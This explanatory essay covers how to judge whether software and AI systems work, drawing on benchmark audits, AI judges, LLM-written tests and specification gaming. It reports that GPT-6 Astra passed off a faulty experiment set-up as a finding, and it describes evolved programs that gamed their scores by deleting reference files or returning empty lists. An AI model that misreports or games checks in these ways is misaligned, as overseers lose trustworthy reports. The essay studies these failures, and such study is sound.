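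The maintainers may also have made mistakes, because they could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and had to find functional problems mostly by reading the code. The models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their code after comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, now more than a year old.

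The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, all of which other experts had merged, but they mostly agreed that the code was close to acceptable. When they estimated how close each solution was to something they could merge, the human solutions averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%. The rejections therefore seem to be weaker evidence that working is a matter of opinion than the 68% figure alone would suggest. Some of the disagreement was probably about style or about standards that had changed since the original decision.

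METR's earlier study of the same question used only 18 tasks and one model, and its own staff reviewed the code. The human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the sample from SWE-bench Verified, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Correct code that fails its tests

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

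In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the original programmer had used but the problem description did not mention. A correct solution that used a different function name would fail because the tests would stop with an import error before checking any diagram.

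In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem description didn't mention. For example, one original pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI selected problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it represents 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 were flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had estimated only 5–10%, partly because maintainers had merged the original solutions. Merging shows that those solutions were acceptable, but not that the tests would accept other correct ones.

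METR's study found far fewer unfair rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid solutions to only one problem. The sample is small, and METR checked whether particular failed solutions were valid, whereas OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. Both findings could be right if most of the failed solutions in METR's sample were wrong.

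Passing a flawed test can also be misleading. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that version 4.1 of the software had introduced this parameter. Its training data had evidently included information about the real solution, so it passed partly from memory.

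These tests consistently failed every solution without a function called "get_annotation", no matter who wrote it or how well it worked. The standard was wrong because the original tests had served to check one programmer's solution, and the benchmark then used them to judge everybody else's. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it in the benchmark, but this didn't prevent the mistake. The later auditors knew that a strong model kept failing the problems they were looking at, which may have helped them notice flaws that the first reviewers missed.

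Other benchmarks have similar problems. In its latest reviews, Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

### Whether an employer would accept the work

Much useful work has no automatic test. Epoch AI therefore gave models some of its own tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and had people grade the results as they would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which covered six models and 11 tasks. The graders used a list of requirements for each task, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65%.

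Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. A model can also earn many points on the easy requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The experiment ran and the report looked complete, but the finding came from a fault in the set-up, much as version B of the housing script used row numbers as incomes.

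In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre, so the same work can meet one realistic human standard but not another.

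No model passed any task, but this result is slightly less striking because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task before the first round. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. If researchers keep removing the tasks that models can do, the models will keep failing the ones that are left. The scores also reflect how well the work suited Epoch, which is only one employer. For example, graders marked down a cluttered graphic by Fable 5.1 after comparing it with a clean one by Epoch's designer. Another organisation might prefer more detail in its graphics, but it would still have no use for an experiment whose supposed discovery came from a faulty set-up.

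### AI-written tests that protect a bug

A machine's ability to judge whether software works depends a good deal on whether it has a standard to apply. Suppose a language model sees only the code of version B and has to write a test for a file without incomes. It can work out that the script will average the row numbers, and write a test that expects 42,000. Version B will pass that test, and if somebody later repairs the fallback, the repaired script will fail it.

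In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested how often models judge an assertion by what the code does rather than what it is meant to do. They took code from 24 Java projects and introduced small errors to make faulty versions. They then paired correct and faulty code with right and wrong assertions about the output, which gave four combinations. When the code was faulty, a model that knew what the code was meant to do should still accept the right assertion, while one that relied on what the code actually did would tend to reject it.

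The four models tested mostly followed the code's actual behaviour. Their accuracy was below 50% in some cases, and they were better at writing assertions than at judging existing ones. They did up to about 15% better when the tests used names chosen by developers instead of automatically generated ones, probably because a name such as "medianIncome" gives some indication of what the programmer wanted, even when the code computes something else. All four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are now old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

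A newer study shows what can happen when a project keeps such tests. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 real pull requests from three Python projects and introduced faults into them. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed. A language model saw the old code and the faulty new code, but never the correct new code, and wrote a test for the change. The researchers then ran each test on both new versions:

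| Result on the faulty code | Result on the correct code | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | reveals the fault |
| passes | fails | enforces the fault |
| passes | passes | cannot tell the two versions apart |
| fails | fails | is invalid |

Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Most of the others gave no useful signal. A programmer who repairs a fault that a test enforces will see the test fail, and may conclude that the repair broke something. After several later changes to the project, 83–91% of the tests that enforced faults still did so. When Charoosaei and colleagues combined faults from many pull requests in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected only 14–30% of them.

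The low share of revealing tests is partly due to the design of the experiment. The model could revise each test up to six times to make it pass on the faulty code. Charoosaei and colleagues chose this procedure because existing tools work similarly and would have discarded any test that still failed. But this gave the model the faulty program as its standard, so the results are better evidence about this way of using models than about whether models can recognise a fault.

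Another step of the same study supports this reading. To make sure that each fault was detectable, the researchers showed a language model the correct and faulty versions of a function together and asked for a test that told them apart. They kept a fault only if the model succeeded, so this step doesn't measure the model's success rate, but it does show that a model could write a working test for every fault in the study once it knew which version was correct.

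Charoosaei and colleagues also describe related studies with contrasting results. In one, writing tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%. In another, with 22,374 program variants, many AI-written tests still matched a program's original behaviour after that behaviour had been changed. Such tests would catch an accidental change but also raise a false alarm over a deliberate one, and the new code alone doesn't show which kind of change it was.

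One remedy is to give the model other evidence of what people intended. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) describes AugmenTest, a method in which a model infers what code is meant to do from its documentation and the developers' comments. But *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) examined 20 ways of generating assertions with language models and found that 75% gave the model the program under test, while only 30% gave it a specification and 20% the program's documentation.

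### How often AI judges agree with experts

After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares AI-assisted reviews with those of engineers. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then investigated each flagged task several times. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

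The two reviews agreed on the kind of flaw in 74% of the cases that the AI-assisted one had flagged. That is reasonable agreement, but the figure is hard to interpret. A researcher made the final decision in the AI-assisted review, so it doesn't measure how often AI alone agrees with people. The engineers could consult the AI's analysis after forming a first opinion. They also gave a task several labels more often, which made a match more likely. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the comparison cannot show how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445.

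The engineers and the AI-assisted review differed most over tests that were too weak. Engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. Weak tests accept wrong solutions. To notice this, a reviewer may have to think of a wrong solution that nobody has submitted. This could explain the difference, though OpenAI doesn't give a reason for it.

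OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may have come from weak tests that accepted incomplete solutions.

An agreement rate can also look impressive when the judge has no skill. Suppose experts accept 90 out of 100 outputs. A program that accepts everything will agree with them 90% of the time and never find a single error. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

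κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge accepts something. In this example both are 0.9, so κ is 0. Konstantinou and colleagues avoided the same problem by reporting accuracy separately for correct and faulty code and for right and wrong assertions.

AI judges may also favour their own work. In Epoch's study, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If training has made a model produce crowded charts, the same training may lead it to give crowded charts high marks. Asking the model to check its own chart would then add little, just as Google's defective core could not expose its own encryption error. People have biases too, and the assessors studied by Oliveira and colleagues accepted false answers because they were well written. But a company can ask someone who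 did not do the work to judge it. If it uses one model for both, the same error can affect both steps.

### Who checks the judge

People test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. But the experts may also be wrong, and checking their verdicts requires more experts or other evidence. Randell raised the same problem when he allowed that a higher system may decide that a judge has failed.

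Disagreement between experts limits what such a comparison can show. Suppose there is a right answer to each question, yes or no, and two experts each find it 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

If two experts each judged correctly 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on whether a solution works 68% of the time. That is the same as the share of old human solutions that METR's maintainers accepted. (The 80% is chosen to give this result, and the maintainers' true accuracy is unknown.) An AI judge that was always right would agree with either expert only 80% of the time, so anyone who treated that expert's verdicts as the truth would conclude that the AI was wrong in 20% of cases. An AI judge that had learned to copy that expert's mistakes would score higher. A high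 rate of agreement with people can therefore show that a judge is similar to them, but not that it is right.

Even the experiments on AI-written tests have this problem. The researchers knew which tests enforced a fault because they had introduced the fault themselves. But they treated the projects' code as correct. If that code contained an unnoticed bug, they might have counted a test for the right behaviour as invalid.

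Sometimes checking the outcome ends the regress of judges checking other judges. An auditor who doubts Horizon's accounts can look for evidence that a sale took place, and a statistician who doubts version B can average the incomes in the complete file. A human judge has no special authority in such cases, and a model might find a missing transaction that five accountants had overlooked.

A maintainer who rejects a patch because it does not suit the project's style, however, may be helping to decide what that style is, and then there is no independent fact for the verdict to match. An AI reviewer without that authority can only predict what the maintainers want. The maintainers could decide that the project's style is whatever the AI reviewer accepts. The reviewer could then set the style as well as apply it, for as long as the maintainers allowed it to.

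## How to choose criteria for whether a system works

Anyone who says what a program must do to count as working is choosing a criterion, just as maintainers do when they decide what counts as good style. Poor criteria are easiest to see when software applies them automatically. In an evolutionary search, a computer makes random changes to a population of programs, scores each one with a fitness function, and copies the better ones into the next generation. An engineer who wants a program for a particular job has to write the fitness function, although the self-copying programs that arose from random bytes spread without one.

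### Pass, crash and the scores in between

The simplest rule gives a program one point if it runs to the end and none if it crashes, but a program that does nothing also gets the point. Requiring the right answer as well fixes this, but nearly every program early in a search will then score zero, so the search can't distinguish a program that is almost correct from one that is far off.

Suppose a program has 20 yes-or-no settings and works with only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. A search that receives only "pass" or "fail" needs about 524,000 runs on average. If the score is instead the number of correct settings, the search can change one setting at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and finish in at most 21 runs. Real programs are harder to search because one change often helps only in combination with another, but a graded score still guides the search.

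*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, GenProg, which repairs faulty programs. The user writes a set of tests, and each candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. A candidate that passes seven of ten tests is likely to have more offspring than one that passes three, even though neither works yet.

A search can also exploit a rule about crashes. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One program had evolved to request a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Under the tournament's rules, the program won many games this way while hardly playing.

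### High scores for useless programs

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a program that sometimes failed to sort its list. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order.

In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores but were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files, which left nothing to compare, and the fitness function gave every program full marks in that case. When researchers on another project limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

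The first correction to a flawed score doesn't always fix it. Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures' scores improved nearly tenfold, but instead of jumping, these creatures, which were long poles with heavy "heads", toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

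Lehman and colleagues also report a lens system that scored twice as well as the best designs from an earlier method. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to rule out.

These stories are first-hand accounts, but Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories are weak evidence of how often such problems happen. In most of them, the researchers noticed the problem by looking at what the programs did. The GenProg teams eventually got properly repaired programs after changing the score or forbidding some behaviours.

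### Misspecification

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call this kind of mistake misspecification. It is the gap between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. "Specification" here includes the training data and the learning algorithm as well as any written rule.

The gap can arise in several places, including the score, as with the sorting program, and the data, as in an experiment on learning. Researchers wanted simulated animals to learn during their lives which objects were edible, but they always alternated food and poison. The networks that evolved ignored the objects almost entirely and reversed whatever had happened last time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

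Kenton and colleagues also give an example in which the choice of learning algorithm matters. Suppose people sometimes interrupt a system during training, and its designer wants it to behave as if interruptions never happened. The standard algorithm Q-learning produces this behaviour, but the similar algorithm SARSA does not. A designer who picks SARSA has misspecified the task even if the rewards are right. The designer may also fail to specify what the system should do in situations that never came up in training.

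This account locates many failures well, but it makes the designer's intention the standard. In version C of the housing script, the script does what the programmer intended, yet the office still has the wrong figure. Kenton and colleagues recognise this difficulty when they ask whose wishes an AI system should follow, listing an individual, a company and all of humanity among the candidates. The thick lens raises another problem, because its designers had presumably never formed an intention about 20-metre lenses. The ideal specification therefore has to include what they would have rejected if asked.

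### Four criteria for one script

Besides checking whether a system conforms to a specification, people can judge it by whether it suits a stated purpose, by whether its error rate is acceptable, or by its expected benefit minus the harm it does. The table applies these criteria to the housing script, assuming that one file in 200 lacks its income column and that the office would accept one wrong mean in 1,000 files.

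| Criterion | Version A: stops with a message | Version B: averages the row numbers | Version C: prints the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the mean of the income column | unclear for a file without incomes | fails | passes |
| Tells the office what a typical household earns | fails | fails | fails |
| At most one wrong mean in 1,000 files | passes, with about five stops | fails, with about five wrong means | passes |
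| Benefit minus harm in this city | a delay | a limit 2,500 too low | a limit 16,800 too high |

Conformity to a specification suits tasks where someone can write down the right result in advance and other people's work depends on that result, such as implementing an encryption format. It also gives a supplier and a customer a way to settle disputes. But a program can pass because the specification left something out, as with the empty list.

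Fitness for purpose would have exposed the problem with version C. But Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) find the term hard to define in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. "Fitness for a product's intended use" is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the seller's claims is not enough, because the seller may claim too little to solve the buyer's problem. Meeting everyone's expectations is too broad, because people also expect things like privacy and fairness, which go beyond whether a product performs its task.

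People may not share an understanding of what a feature does. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about correctness are often about meaning. When Facebook added an angry face to its reactions, users knew that liking a post helped promote it, but they didn't know whether the angry face would promote or demote it. Until users and designers agree on that, they have no common purpose to judge the button by.

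An error rate suits learned systems, such as the one that wrote captions for pictures, because nobody can list every right output. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, propose calling such a system correct if its results stay above chosen thresholds, much as people judge a medical test by how reliably it detects an infection. By this standard, a system accidentally built with the wrong settings could be more correct than the one its developers intended.

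This criterion always needs another one to define an error. In the table, version C passes only because that row counts wrong means as errors. Results can also change in use, so Lavazza and Morasca recommend monitoring a system after release and setting limits on both its average result and how much its results vary between test sets.

Users also need to know about the errors they are supposed to tolerate, but Version B gave its answer of 42,000 without any warning of error. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues mention BlinkDB, a database system that saves time by answering from a sample of the data and shows error bars with each result. A user who sees wide error bars can ask for a slower, more accurate answer.

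An error threshold is not much use when estimates of a system's error rate are far apart. In 2014, journalists found that some international students in Britain had paid others to take their English tests. The testing company then used voice recognition to look for cheats and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, according to National Audit Office figures that Raji and colleagues quote. The government began cancelling visas. Experts later estimated the method's error rate at between 1% and 30%. If such a rate applied to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,200 of them were mistaken.

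Judging by benefit and harm is often the best way to choose between imperfect systems, because it accounts for how much each error matters. But a single outcome can be misleading. In the table, version B does less harm than version C because this city happens to have 83,999 households. In a city with 29,999, the same fallback would print 15,000. The comparison should rest on the expected harm over all the files the script will handle, which is much harder to estimate than the harm from one run.

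### When stopping is better than guessing

Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 requests. System A answers 900 correctly and stops with a message on the other 100. System B answers 950 correctly and gives wrong answers to the other 50 without warning. B is more accurate, but A makes fewer silent errors. To compare them overall, somebody has to decide how much weight to give a correct answer, a stop with a message and a silent error.

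Give each correct answer +1, each stop −1 and each silent error −k. Then

A: 900 − 100 = 800
B: 950 − 50k

so B is better only if 950 − 50k > 800, which means k < 3. If a silent error does more than three times as much damage as a stop, the less accurate system is the better choice.

The price of a stop matters as well. If a stop costs s, A scores 900 − 100s, and B is better when

k < 1 + 2s

When users can easily get the answer elsewhere, s may be close to 0, and B is better only if k is below 1. If nothing can take over when the system stops, as with the navigation computers on the first Ariane 5 rocket, s may be 10 or more. B is then better for any k below 21, so a system that keeps running with some wrong results may well be preferable. A buyer choosing between the systems faces the same kind of trade-off as a chatbot choosing between guessing and abstaining.

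Stops have another advantage that the first calculation ignores. System A identifies the 100 requests that still need attention, whereas B's 50 errors are somewhere among 1,000 normal-looking answers. Suppose the company has people check every answer from B, at a cost of c each, and an error they catch costs no more than a stop. B then scores

950 − 50 − 1,000c = 900 − 1,000c

and is better than A only if c is below 0.1. Checking an answer would have to cost less than a tenth of what a correct answer is worth.

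These sums are less exact than they look, because k is an average over errors whose costs may differ enormously. If 49 of B's errors cost 0.5 each and one costs 500, the average is about 10.5. A trial of 1,000 requests might easily miss the expensive one, and the company would then estimate k at 0.5 and choose B.

The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Raji and colleagues report that an automated system in Michigan wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment fraud, and that one of those accused had to file for bankruptcy. Even if the state had saved money overall, that would not have made the system acceptable to him. When a system can harm people this way, a sensible buyer would first set a limit on such errors, then compare the total scores of the systems that meet it.

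### Legal standards

Courts and regulators already use several of these criteria. Under the EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive, digital content and services that traders supply to consumers must conform in two ways. They must match the contract, including any particular purpose that the consumer made known and the trader accepted. They must also meet objective requirements, such as being fit for what people normally use such products for and performing as consumers can reasonably expect. A trader can depart from the objective requirements only if the consumer was specifically told of the departure and expressly agreed to it, so a trader can't make a useless program conform just by writing a contract that promises very little.

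Raji and colleagues explain that American warranty law makes a similar distinction for goods. One implied warranty requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes. Another requires them to be fit for the buyer's particular purpose, if the seller knows that purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement. Version C of the housing script would probably breach the second warranty, despite printing the right mean, if that warranty covered the script and the office had told the seller it wanted to know what a typical household earned.

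Liability for injuries follows a different criterion. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the rules, expressly reject fitness for use as the test, so a chess program that loses every game is not defective in this sense. Products whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, are an exception, because an alarm that fails to sound during a fire is dangerous.

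The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud. The standard is what the public at large expects, so neither one anxious customer nor the manufacturer can set it alone. Warnings don't excuse an otherwise unsafe product. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, so a product can be found defective without establishing who made a mistake. An older product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, whereas Floridi and colleagues would judge a type of software by comparing it with alternatives.

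A defect is easier to prove when the malfunction is obvious. If a glass bottle explodes in ordinary use, the court presumes that it was defective. Silent errors will rarely be so obvious, but courts can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult.

Many harmful errors fall outside the directive. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally, but not for purely financial loss. A family that lost its rent support because of version B would need another legal basis for a claim. The directive also counts software as a product, but not information. If a chatbot invents the capacity of a lift and someone is hurt, it isn't obvious whether the chatbot's answer counts as software or information.

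These rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than first set, following the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Member states must also put the rules into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and another twelve countries had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In October, EU lawmakers were still divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

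*EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that European and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August. The Act relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. It also takes this purpose from sales material and public statements, so a provider cannot narrow it just by putting a disclaimer in the manual.

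A case in Raji and colleagues' paper shows why this matters. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition software, at its default setting, to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence, but its own promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it had not known to change the default.

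### Establishing first that a system works at all

Raji and colleagues think that debates about AI too often assume that the product works. For example, audits of hiring software commonly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether its scores predict how well people do the job. If the scores don't predict this, the test is useless to an employer even if the selection is made fairer.

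To show how widespread the problem is, they took a public collection of more than 800 incidents and controversies, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures by type:

| Kind of failure | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | impossible in concept | inferring criminality from a face |
| | impossible in practice | predicting crime from police records that omit much of it |
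| Engineering | design | a test for cheats with too little protection for the innocent |
| | implementation | a benefits formula in Idaho built on corrupt data |
| | missing safety feature | a smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident |
| After release | lack of robustness | a search engine that listed what not to do in a seizure as advice |
| | deliberate attack | masks that fool face recognition |
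| | unexpected use | police searching with unsuitable photographs |
| Communication | false or overstated claims | "AI" accounting done mostly by human accountants |
| | misrepresented abilities | face recognition sold to police with a low default threshold |

They start with this question for practical reasons. Weighing a working product's benefits against its drawbacks may involve difficult disputes about values, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh. Claims about performance are also easier to measure than most claims about ethics, and consumer protection law already deals with products that fail to do what the seller promised.

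This seems right for impossible tasks, and better AI will not change that. No model can recover a crime that nobody recorded, or find a connection between faces and criminality that doesn't exist. The examples of the other kinds predate today's language models. Raji and colleagues also selected cases in which something had gone wrong, so the collection wasn't meant to show what share of AI products fail.

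It is harder to ask first whether a system works at all when it works to some extent. If the voice recognition test wrongly accused 1% of students, some officials would say it worked, and if it wrongly accused 30%, hardly anyone would. Between those figures, deciding whether it works at all means deciding how many false accusations are tolerable, the kind of weighing Raji and colleagues hoped to postpone.

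The same outcome may be a failure for one group and a success for another. Raji and colleagues describe an automated welfare system in Indiana, part of a $1.4 billion contract, that led to 54% more denials of applications. If the system was meant to give eligible people their benefits, that increase strongly suggests it failed. An official who mainly wanted to reduce spending might have been pleased with it, but would find it difficult to defend the system publicly on those grounds. This is a good reason to make agencies state the system's purpose, and the error rates they will accept, before they sign the contract.
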